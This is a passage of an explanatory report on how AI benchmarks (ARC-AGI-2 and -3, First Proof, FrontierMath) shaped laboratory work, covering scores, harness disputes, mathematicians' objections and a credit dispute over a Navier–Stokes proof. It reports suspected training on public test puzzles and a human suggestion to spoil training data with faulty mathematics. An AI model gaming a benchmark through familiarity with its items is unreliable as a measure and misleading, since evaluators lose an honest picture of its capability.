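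Official statements confirm that discoveries by AI companies prompted the warning, but do not say what they were. The only detailed public example comes from Anthropic, which had published four theoretical papers two days earlier. They concern lattices, regular grids of points in a very large number of dimensions. Some encryption is secure because it is extremely hard to find particular points in such a grid.

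Anthropic found the results with unreleased Claude models. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that one new algorithm, run on a quantum computer, would solve some of the problems behind two post-quantum standards faster than earlier methods. The speedup applies only to keys far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in one type of lattice, while the other three papers raised its confidence in another. OpenAI's list of ten results in August included a proof that a central lattice problem is hard even to solve approximately, so AI mathematics can support encryption as well as weaken it.

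The Anthropic papers are probably not the whole reason for the warning. The two standards they examine are among those the government wants everyone to adopt, so a new doubt about them, even a small one, would be an odd reason to hurry. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, moved its deadline for upgrading from 2029 to 2027 "based on new information", according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Post-Quantum Shift Amid AI Advances* reports that the government has not confirmed whether its warning concerns only Anthropic's published work. Other discoveries, perhaps about older encryption, may remain secret.

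The case is still a fair example of what faster progress in mathematics could put at risk. British and American authorities aim to finish replacing vulnerable encryption by the start of 2031, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read later. If AI can break a widely used encryption system a year sooner, defenders have one year less to finish an already slow replacement, and they cannot protect data that others have already copied. No official has linked the discoveries to a benchmark, and Anthropic never had the access to FrontierMath that OpenAI bought.

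## March 2025 to December 2026: ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and how laboratories responded

ARC Prize's puzzles are a clearer case than research mathematics for judging what a benchmark adds. In mathematics, AI companies could choose famous problems posed long before, so it is hard to tell what a new benchmark added. Nobody outside AI research needs a coloured grid completed, so when a company puts effort into one, the benchmark is probably the reason. After OpenAI's o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grids, in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, in March 2026. By September 2026 the best models had scored above 90% on both, though on ARC-AGI-3 only with their makers' memory features switched on.

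### A harder set of grids

ARC-AGI-2 tests whether a model can reason through puzzles that take many steps. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's report on the later games, a solver may have to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol stands for. People take about five minutes to solve one of these puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. The organisers tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only the ones that at least two people solved independently.

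The ARC-AGI-2 contest ran from March to November 2025. Turnout was similar to the year before: ARC Prize counted 1,455 teams, 25 more, and 15,154 entries, about 15% fewer. Researchers submitted far more papers for a separate award, 90 compared with 47. The best score on the private puzzles was 24%, so nobody won the main award for reaching 85%.

Two researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget, had the best score. According to NVIDIA, they further trained a model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Their method built on the published code of the ARChitects, the 2024 winners, and added many computer-generated practice puzzles. The method cost $0.20 per puzzle. The founders had hoped for this kind of borrowing when they required winners to publish.

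### Refining one answer at a time

ARC Prize called the "refinement loop" the main theme of the 2025 contest. In its simplest form, a system writes a program for one puzzle, checks it against the worked examples and uses the errors to write a better one. In the puzzle where the solver completes an L-shape into a square, a first program might put a yellow square to the right of the top pink one. This program would reproduce the first example but fail on the second, where the yellow square belongs at the lower left. The system would then give both results to a language model, which might propose a program that fills the missing corner. That program would reproduce both examples, so the system would run it on the test grid.

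This resembles hill-climbing, but it improves the answer to a single puzzle rather than the model. It also needs a program that can check each attempt, which is possible because every ARC puzzle includes worked examples.

Two contestants, Jeremy Berman and E. Pang, had language models rewrite programs over many rounds. Berman's programs were instructions in ordinary language, while Pang's were in Python and drew on a library that the system built as it ran. The start-up Poetiq used a similar loop with commercial models. ARC Prize confirmed that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, while the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. About a month later, Poetiq reported 75% with GPT-5.2 for under $8 per puzzle, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). That score was for the public puzzles, so it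 is weaker evidence.

ARC Prize also counts test-time training as refinement, because it improves a model's parameters for one puzzle in small steps. The winner of the 2025 paper award, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, built a model with only 7 million parameters that revises its answer up to 16 times. It solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 and 8% of ARC-AGI-2. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's entry had 76,000 parameters and no prior training. It learned each puzzle in about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card and solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1. A company that sells chatbots would have had little reason to try either design, so these are good examples of a benchmark redirecting research.

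ARC Prize sees the same loop in commercial reasoning models, which write out an attempt, notice a fault and revise it. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and the slower Deep Think version used 138,000. This behavior can't be credited to the benchmark, since laboratories had developed long reasoning on mathematics. ARC Prize (2025) claims only that ARC "catalyzed" several open-source refinement methods, which is plainly true of systems that people wrote for its puzzles. ARC Prize concedes that the harnesses it has seen work only in one domain, though it expects more general versions to become part of commercial models.

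### Green is 3 and magenta is 6

Laboratories may have raised their scores on ARC-AGI's grid puzzles by training on similar ones. The one confirmed case is o3, which OpenAI trained on 300 of the public puzzles. For other models, ARC Prize's main evidence comes from a check it ran on Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI stores each colour as a digit, and ARC Prize sent the model the digits without mentioning the benchmark or any colours. But the model's reasoning treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as the benchmark does.

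Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green, so the model had almost certainly seen ARC material in training. It could have picked up the colours from ordinary web pages, because the public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with code and papers about them. The evidence covers only one model and does not show that Google generated practice puzzles or set out to raise its score. ARC Prize wrote that overfitting of this kind was occurring "accidentally or intentionally, although we cannot determine which", and that it could not measure how much the familiarity helped. Shuffling the digits would partly answer this, because a model that works out each rule afresh should do about as well with any numbering.

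The case for deliberate training is otherwise circumstantial. The NVIDIA team's result shows that training on generated puzzles can raise even a small model's score, and a laboratory could generate far more of them. Four companies published ARC-AGI scores in 2025, so they also had a motive to train for the benchmark. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 had scored above 90% on both grid versions by July 2026. How much of that came from practice on similar puzzles is unknown.

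### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 makes it harder to raise a score by practising on the public puzzles. Earlier versions had far more public puzzles than private ones, and the two sets were similar. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and its designers made the private games harder and deliberately different from the public ones. It also tests whether a player can find the evidence, decide what the goal is and plan how to reach it, which the earlier grid puzzles could not test because they gave the solver all the evidence at once.

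In the public game ls20, the player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells with no text. It can press direction keys, and by trying one it learns which shape it controls. By bumping into things, it learns that the screen is a maze. Stepping on a certain switch changes an icon on the far side of the screen. The player must notice this connection, then work out what the change is for and find its way to the goal. It has three lives. Pressing keys at random would win the first level about once in 355 attempts. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

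The score depends on how few moves a model needs the first time it plays a game. Thinking does not count as a move. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of moves a good human first-timer needed by the number the model needed, then squares the result. If the person needed 10 moves, a model that needs 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 4%. To save money, ARC Prize stops a model at about five times the human figure. A model can score slightly more than 100% on a level, but not on a whole game.

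Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. A model that matches people on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. If it needs twice as many moves as people on those three levels, it scores 10%.

These rules help explain why the first scores were so low. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.50% for the best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model that finished only the first level of every game, using five times as many moves as a human, would score about 0.27%, so a model scoring below 1% may still have completed some levels. The scores also depended on details of the scoring method. In the results ARC Prize first published in March, reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 had 0.25%. By the April revision,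 ARC Prize had changed its human baseline and raised the limit on each level's score, and the two models had swapped places.

The headline claim that people solve 100% of the games also needs careful reading. ARC Prize had ten people try each game and kept it if at least two finished every level, so a game could count as solvable by humans even if eight of the ten failed to finish it. OpenAI later estimated from the published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

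ARC Prize barred custom harnesses from its official ranking. It had paid researchers to build some around three public games and then tested them on the others. With a harness from a team at Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that such software mostly contains its designers' understanding of particular games. For the ranking, it gave every model the same short prompt and no tools.

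### OpenAI's two settings

Scores stayed near zero for a few months and then rose fast. The table gives results on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's standard harness.

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
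| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% was about 18 times its predecessor's score, but it looked poor beside the model's mathematics results, and Anthropic's Opus 5 then scored almost four times as high. On 29 July OpenAI published an explanation, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which begins by describing the company's puzzlement at the result.

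OpenAI's staff read GPT-5.6 Sol's games and found two problems with the harness. After every move, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning and kept only the past moves and brief notes, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, and the model lost its early discoveries. OpenAI reran the public games with its own software, which keeps the reasoning and summarises a long record instead of cutting it. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many tokens.

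OpenAI had a commercial interest in this finding, since the post ends by advising customers to use its newer programming interface. The comparison also covers only the public games, which ARC Prize considers easier and never uses for official scores. If the settings had the same proportional effect on the semi-private games, they would have raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to about 22%, still below Opus 5's.

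ARC Prize replied that it tests every company's models without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the dispute was mainly about whether the official harness used an older kind of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features the connection to Anthropic's models already had. If it did, part of Opus 5's lead came from the harness.

OpenAI had the better argument on the narrow question of whether a model should keep its reasoning between moves. Unlike the Duke harness, keeping that reasoning gives the model no hints about any game, and people playing these games remember what they were thinking. ARC Prize's rule against custom software was meant to keep out human help, but it also prevented models from remembering their earlier reasoning.

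The episode shows that a low score on a prominent benchmark can get a laboratory's attention. But OpenAI responded by examining the test, turning on two features that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex already had, and publishing a higher score. This did not make GPT-5.6 Sol more capable, and nothing in the post suggests that the company changed how it trained its models.

ARC Prize gave laboratories more direct help by diagnosing their models' failures. OpenAI credits the foundation's analysis of GPT-5.5 with prompting its own. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize downloaded the logs and reasoning from every public game the two models had played, then catalogued their mistakes, such as failing to carry what they learned from one level to the next. Developers can act on an account of why a model fails more easily than on a score. Critics who fear faster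 progress would therefore have good reason to object to this help, though a foundation that wants faster progress would count it as a success.

### Better models or better test conditions

On 3 September ARC Prize published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One used the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other used a "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long records, much as OpenAI had asked. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs for different amounts of reasoning:

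| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, standard harness | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Astra performed almost perfectly at every effort level when its memory was intact. Without its memory, more thinking helped a great deal, presumably because the model could recover some of what it had lost. More thinking also saved money because the model needed fewer moves.

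Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the site's own launch story made the same comparison. The two figures come from different harnesses, and the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%.

That comparison also gives a rough estimate of how much of the rise came from the model. The score rose 92 points, from 7.8% to 99.9%. Astra gained 55 of those points on the standard harness, which leaves 37 for memory. If OpenAI had instead added memory first and GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 22%, memory would account for about 15 points and the new model for 77. In either order, the better model accounts for most of the gain, roughly 60% to 85%.

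The scoring rule squares efficiency, which makes the improvement look more abrupt than it was. If a model finished every level at the same efficiency, a score of 7.8% would mean it needed 3.6 times as many moves as a person, and 62.7% would mean about 1.3 times as many. A roughly threefold gain in efficiency would therefore raise the score eightfold. This is only an approximation, because weaker models failed to finish many levels.

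The way a game is shown to the model also matters, though the evidence is disputed. ARC Prize thinks models can read the grids well enough, since the Duke harness succeeded with the same input. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, disagrees. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 as a table of numbers, and it used 200 to 300 moves without reaching the goal. With a picture, it needed 12 to 24 moves. When it could also write programs to search for a route, it needed 6, fewer than the human baseline of about 10. Banwait ran each condition only once, on a game that had been public for over a year, so the model may have known it. Still, the difference is so large that presentation probably matters.

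OpenAI could still have trained Astra on games like these. ARC Prize says it tries to discount scores that come from such preparation, but it tests models through companies' servers and cannot see how they were trained. The July embarrassment probably had little influence on Astra, since an early version was already solving open mathematical problems by 1 August. But a laboratory could have started training on such games much earlier, because ARC Prize released its first three sample games in July 2025. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. That could be a general skill or the result of practice on many similar games.

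### What ARC Prize claims

Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The foundation had said that an AI would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human efficiency on private games it had never seen. With the adapter, Astra matched it on the semi-private games less than six months after the benchmark's release. ARC Prize still said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to claim it. This is consistent with Chollet's position in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived once nobody can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On that view, each version of the benchmark measures one remaining gap, and once AI closes it, the organisers look for another.

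ARC Prize says its tests have repeatedly identified turning points in AI, including the arrival of reasoning systems and capable agents. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* overstates this record by calling ARC-AGI-1 the only benchmark that precisely identified the arrival of "fluid" reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. OpenAI had shown the jump three months before o3's ARC-AGI-1 score, when it published o1's mathematics results. ARC-AGI-1 did add evidence that the new ability extended to puzzles that require no specialist knowledge.

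ARC Prize has also always been open about wanting to influence what people work on. When it became a non-profit, ARC Prize (2025) contrasted itself with benchmarks that measure AI risk through very difficult exam questions, and said its aim was "to inspire progress". It named four companies that were trying to solve ARC-AGI: Basis AI, Tufa Labs, Agemo and Symbolica. At least two of them went on to work on ARC-AGI-3. Tufa Labs won a trial contest on early ARC-AGI-3 games in the summer of 2025, and Symbolica built a harness that solved all three public trial games. Both are small companies, and neither makes the most capable models.

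### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize doubled its prize money to $2 million for 2026. Its competition page now lists "Accelerate the discovery of AGI" as one of its goals. Contestants on the ARC-AGI-3 track run their programs on a single graphics card for up to nine hours, and the earlier rules on internet access and published code still apply.

The first interim awards went to the leaders at the end of June. ARC Prize (2026) gave first place to Tufa Labs, whose system uses Qwen 3.6, a freely available language model, and plays by writing and running Python. The team found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse, and that most of its gains came from better base models and from giving the model images. The second- and third-place systems show pictures of the game to Google's Gemma model. All three rely on models that large companies trained and released, so the open contest depends heavily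 on those companies' work.

Scores on the hidden games were very low by the standards of commercial models. Banwait gives 1.21% for Tufa Labs' system, 0.87% for the runner-up and 16.53% for his own entry by November. His system converts each screen into a description of objects and their relations before the language model processes it. It also runs on a newer model than the June winner's, so the better score does not come from his method alone. He lists several systems whose developers claim close to 100% on the public games, but the developers scored these systems themselves, with unrestricted access to commercial models. His first attempt, which adapted one of those harnesses to the contest's limits, never scored above 0.27% on the hidden games.

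Case and Danger report a score of 31.53% on the leaderboard of the contest's ARC-AGI-2 track in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They combined NVIDIA's winning entry from 2025 with their own program, which uses no neural network and costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Their entry is another example of contestants building on published code. OpenAI's model had passed 90% on the same benchmark months earlier, so open methods are still far behind on accuracy, although they cost much less to run.

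ARC Prize scheduled the official results for 4 December 2026, so these scores are interim or self-reported. This is the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 track, and the organisers have guaranteed its main award to the best team even if nobody reaches 85%. They will publish future models' ARC-AGI-3 scores from both harnesses. Case and Danger describe the next version, ARC-AGI-4, as a test of open-ended innovation.

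## 2025 and 2026: mathematicians and other experts on writing problems for AI

Unlike ARC Prize's puzzles, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam depended on specialists willing to write hard questions and work out the answers. By 2026 mathematicians were arguing in public about whether anyone should do this work. Some had started their own test, First Proof, partly because they distrusted what AI companies published about themselves.

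### Why experts write problems

Pay is probably not the main reason experts write these problems. Epoch AI paid modestly for work that only a specialist can do, and most contributors to Humanity's Last Exam received no money.

Curiosity seems to matter more. In *First Proof, Second Proof*, Gilbert describes a workshop she attended where mathematicians prepared about 20 problems for First Proof's second round. She had been burned out and demoralised, and the work left her "curious, fascinated, and awakened". The group also discussed whether they should be paid. Mathematicians usually share problems freely, but Gilbert notes that a business would pay for such work and that the data is "incredibly valuable".

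A junior colleague at the workshop gave AI models several recent papers from his field and asked them for follow-up questions. They produced one that would make a research paper if answered, which left him "stunned, excited, and demoralized all at the same time".

Others want reliable measurements. Daniel Spielman of Yale, a founder of First Proof, complained in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that almost all papers about people using language models come from the companies that make them and read a bit like advertisements. Another founder, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, said in Howlett's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (2026) that the team wanted to be able to tell young people what the field would look like in a few years.

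This evidence comes from very few people, almost all of them in mathematics. Gilbert describes one workshop, and the complaints about FrontierMath came from a few online comments and six mathematicians whom Carina Hong did not name. Humanity's Last Exam had nearly 1,000 contributors, but none of these accounts reports what its ecologists or classicists thought of the work afterwards.

### What they object to

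Some experts fear that hard problems help companies build dangerous AI sooner, and this fear almost made one FrontierMath contributor withdraw. They have more reason to worry if skill at mathematics leads to general ability. Drew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told The Washington Post (*This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken*) that some companies chose mathematics as "a proxy for almost any activity that requires a lot of intelligence".

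Mathematicians also fear for their own profession, which even perfectly safe AI could harm. In *Mathematicians need to act*, Tasmin, a 24-year-old doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, points out that doctoral students learn to do research by extending known results a little, and that language models are now good at this kind of work. Tasmin expects talented young people to leave the field if they feel they add nothing.

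Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto was more cheerful in March 2026, when he told Howlett he expected AI tools to help him do the best work of his life. In August he gave a talk at OpenAI's offices called "The End of Mathematics", about a worst case he still considers unlikely. Refusing to write benchmark problems would do little to prevent this harm, because companies can also test their models on famous open problems.

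Another complaint is that companies benefit from the work of people who never agreed to help them. Many FrontierMath contributors learned only in January 2025 that OpenAI could see their solutions. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist of AI at Leiden University, complains more broadly in Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* that AI developers use mathematicians' work "without their consent". Problem writers do consent, but they cannot judge the consequences if they don't know who will receive the problems.

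Finally, mathematicians worry about losing control of unpublished ideas. Tasmin has a strategy for proving a new result and thinks another mathematician would need three to six months to write it up, in about 70 pages. A leading AI model that knew the strategy might do it for about $200. Tasmin therefore expects mathematicians to become more secretive. Anyone who writes a research-level problem for an AI company takes a similar risk, since the solution may be part of the writer's unfinished paper.

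### First Proof's two rounds

In February 2026 eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research in *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026). Most were lemmas, small results that mathematicians prove on the way to a larger theorem. The team had already answered each question with a proof of about five pages or less, but had only put the proofs online as encrypted copies that models could not read. Anyone could try the questions until the team released the answers on 13 February.

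The answers to the team's ten questions are proofs, which human experts must read. The team contrasted them with FrontierMath's short answers, which are graded automatically. The team took no funding, and its members agreed not to work for AI companies while they contributed. They considered ten questions too few for a benchmark, and a typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year.

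In the team's own trials, the best public models had solved two of the ten problems. Amateurs and professionals who built harnesses around public models solved one more during the public test, according to Howlett. OpenAI's entry appeared to contain five correct proofs and Google DeepMind's six, though experts disagreed about one of Google's. Together, AI systems at least partially solved as many as eight problems, so the two companies both succeeded on only about three. Litt said the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

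It was hard to tell how much of this the models had done alone. OpenAI wrote that for some problems it had used human judgment to pick the best of a few attempts, and that its process was "not as clean as we would like". The mathematician Michael Harris described this human input as strictly against the project's rules in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner. The organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules in the first round. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers also found some answers nearly impossible to check.

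They therefore set up a non-profit foundation and ran the second round themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the changes:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | February 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | participants | First Proof |
| Who checked the answers | mathematicians in an online discussion | 30 expert referees |
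| Funding | none | foundations, plus donations from AI companies |
| Problems solved by at least one system | up to 8 of 10, some only partially | 7 of 10 |

Only publicly available models could take part, either directly or through a harness. First Proof tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which OpenAI entered, and harnesses from three university teams, one of which included Terence Tao. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, and at least two referees graded each solution as if it were a journal submission. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor corrections.

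The best system got six or seven problems basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*. For two others, referees thought at least one answer might be repairable with substantial work. No system made real progress on the remaining problem, in geometry, which its author had solved in about two weeks, working on it a third of the time. Yet one system used a method new to the referees to solve a problem on random processes that had taken its authors four to five weeks.

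The systems would probably have scored higher on a typical sample of lemmas, because First Proof left out problems that a standard model could solve quickly. Before the test, the writers tried their problems on several standard models with a 30-minute limit, and those models failed all ten of the problems that First Proof kept.

### How far the design meets the objections

First Proof handles the problem of undisclosed service best. Its organisers have published their rules and the names of their donors. They accepted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic and expected money from Google's charitable arm, but none of this money goes to the editors or directors. No company owns the problems, whereas OpenAI owns most of FrontierMath. A company whose system First Proof tests still helps to pay for the test, but the referees did not know which system had written which answer.

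First Proof protects writers' control over their unpublished work fairly well. Writers agreed not to discuss their problems with AI systems, except through a service that promised not to retain the data. They also chose which result to share, and First Proof published the writers' solutions a few days after the test.

It offers less protection against uncredited borrowing. One problem, by Richard Schwartz, was a variation on a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had already proved. Three systems solved it by adapting his published proof, and several answers copied his terminology and labels, sometimes line by line, without citing him. The organisers wrote that a human who did this would be accused of plagiarism.

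The design also makes First Proof nearly useless for hill-climbing. Two systems would have to differ by more than four of the ten problems for the gap to be statistically significant, and First Proof cannot reuse a problem after publishing it.

However, the organisers publish everything, including the referees' reports. At least two referees judged each of the 39 AI-written answers, which makes at least 78 expert judgments. The reports show habits in the AI's proofs that developers might want to correct, such as explaining routine steps at length while skipping the hardest one. There are too few reports to train a model on, but a company could use them as a guide to hiring its own experts.

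First Proof also gives companies a public target. Gilbert writes that OpenAI wanted to "win" and was planning to sell shares to the public. The organisers scheduled a third round for August to October 2026, which gave companies time to prepare.

No test design could remove the fear about the profession, because the test exists to find out how well-founded that fear is. *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026) describes the test as an attempt to regain control of the story that technology companies were telling about mathematics.

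### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, historians and others met at Leiden University in the Netherlands. Sixteen people then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which they published on 2 June. The mathematician Jim Portegies led the group, which also included Harris, Ochigame and Johannes Schmitt, who had helped create a benchmark of research-level proofs. The International Mathematical Union, the field's main global body, endorsed the text, and more than 3,000 people had signed it by August, according to The Washington Post.

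The group asks mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take responsibility for the correctness of their papers and credit the people whose ideas they use. It wants publishers to let authors keep their work out of training data, and governments to regulate the AI industry. It also wants mathematicians who work with companies to be free to speak openly about those companies' policies.

The declaration gives no advice on whether to write benchmark problems for companies, but parts of it are relevant. The group objects to companies using particular mathematical tasks as misleading evidence of a product's general reasoning ability. It also notes that companies use mathematical work to train general-purpose AI. It recommends that mathematicians enter only partnerships that respect the declaration's values, and withdraw from harmful work if necessary.

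A mathematician could use these principles to decline a project like FrontierMath or to accept one with better terms. But mathematicians could not have followed them in 2024, because OpenAI's role in FrontierMath was secret.

The declaration probably doesn't take a firmer position because of how the group worked. Silicon Reckoner describes the members' relations to AI as "extremely varied", and Ochigame told Gizmodo that they published the text only after reaching full consensus. A group that included both critics of the industry and a benchmark builder was unlikely to agree on a boycott. Tasmin found the declaration's statements intelligent and unobjectionable but thought they did not go far enough.

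### Refusing and taking part

Tasmin advises mathematicians, "Do not work for AI companies. This includes unpaid labour." Tasmin also says they should not check proofs for these companies or accept free subscriptions from them. Tasmin's later essay *The AI dissenter viewpoint* extends the argument to benchmarks: "When we offer our expertise to help mathematically benchmark models, we feed AI hype." A footnote adds that even a sober assessment of what the models cannot do feeds this hype.

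Companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at all cognitive tasks. Tasmin compares this to making highly contagious pathogens, because success itself would be a disaster. Anyone who accepts the comparison should refuse to help, even if the project seems likely to fail. Tasmin wants a worldwide pause in AI development and a boycott by mathematicians until the pause begins.

The remark about hype is the weakest part of the case against benchmarks. If even a report of failures helps the companies, then no independent measurement is acceptable, and the public must rely on what the companies publish. First Proof's founders started their project to change that. Press coverage of the second round gives some support to both sides. One headline included a "C–" grade for AI, while Johnson's was about whether AI meant the end of mathematics as a human endeavour.

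A boycott would also have to be almost complete to deprive companies of hard problems. FrontierMath needed only about 60 mathematicians, and Epoch AI's Erdős set needed only one to choose the problems. Tasmin concedes that people could secretly break a ban and that the position is unlikely to win out, but argues that a duty still holds when it is hard to carry out. One tactic Tasmin suggests considering, publishing faulty mathematics to spoil training data, would also mislead human readers.

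The case for taking part, by contrast, assumes that AI will transform mathematics whether or not mathematicians cooperate. On that view, those who are involved can at least measure it honestly and argue for better terms. Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, who helped write the Leiden Declaration, also attended an August meeting of about 40 people at OpenAI's offices about the future of mathematics.

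In July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who helped organise that meeting, received what The Washington Post calls the field's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. At the ceremony he announced that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety, which shocked many colleagues. The newspaper does not give his reasons, but the choice makes sense for someone who takes the dangers seriously and thinks he can reduce them more effectively from inside a company.

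Tasmin also recommends work on AI safety, but doubts that the safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic do good on balance. Tasmin expects companies to hire disillusioned mathematicians to solve problems the companies themselves are creating. Safety research and benchmark writing can have very different effects on how fast AI advances, so Tsimerman's decision does not settle whether experts should write test problems.

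### The dispute over credit

The fear of losing control over unpublished work became much more concrete in September 2026. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used several companies' AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex, to solve problems closely related to the Navier–Stokes question. Late on 7 September Buckmaster announced their result on the equations for fluids without viscosity, and the next day OpenAI announced its proof for Navier–Stokes.

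According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard about the pair's progress and then adopted their method to solve the full problem. He also asked whether private material from his use of Codex had played a role. He says that in a call on 6 September, OpenAI offered him sole authorship of a paper on its Navier–Stokes result that would acknowledge the company's model. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team, wanted to exclude Alpöge because he worked for a competitor, Buckmaster says. He says that when he threatened to go to the press, he was asked, "Why would you ruin your career?"

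Bubeck denied trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work and apologised for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. He told reporters that OpenAI's model had independently solved the problem without viscosity by totally different means, Scientific American reports. After seeing the pair's work, Sam Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, and acknowledged that the rumours behind OpenAI's effort had been about Anthropic's models.

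Both proofs relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed in Spain, according to Quanta Magazine. Some similarity between the proofs would therefore not show that either side had copied the other. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

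The question about Codex is harder to settle. OpenAI said it had not looked at the two men's data while working on the proof, but Axios quotes its admission that it "cannot rule out" that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian magazine quotes a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system. Both statements could be true if any data that reached the model was more than two months old. Only OpenAI has the records that could show whether it was.

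Other mathematicians became involved in the dispute. Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, reports that 25 Fields Medallists signed an open letter on 11 September criticising AI laboratories for putting competitive speed ahead of verification, attribution and the sharing of understanding. According to *A Modest Proposal*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, a group on mathematics and AI also formed to advise OpenAI on how to handle its claims to have solved major problems.

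Buckmaster and Alpöge were doing their own research, not writing test problems, but the dispute matters to people who write them. By its own account, OpenAI put thousands of agents to work on a problem because of a rumour that someone had solved it. A mathematician who submits an unpublished problem tells a company that a solution exists and is probably short, even if the answer stays secret. First Proof limits this risk by using small lemmas and publishing the solutions soon after the test. A private benchmark of unpublished research results would expose its writers to the risk for longer, whatever the contract said about training.

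## 2024 to 2026: did the three tests change what laboratories worked on?

Mathematicians who refuse to write test problems assume that such problems influence what AI companies do. Companies publish very little about how they choose projects, so outsiders infer any influence from dates, scores and a few remarks by staff. What this evidence can prove depends on whether the claim is that the tests changed what companies worked on or that they sped up progress.

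### What would count as evidence

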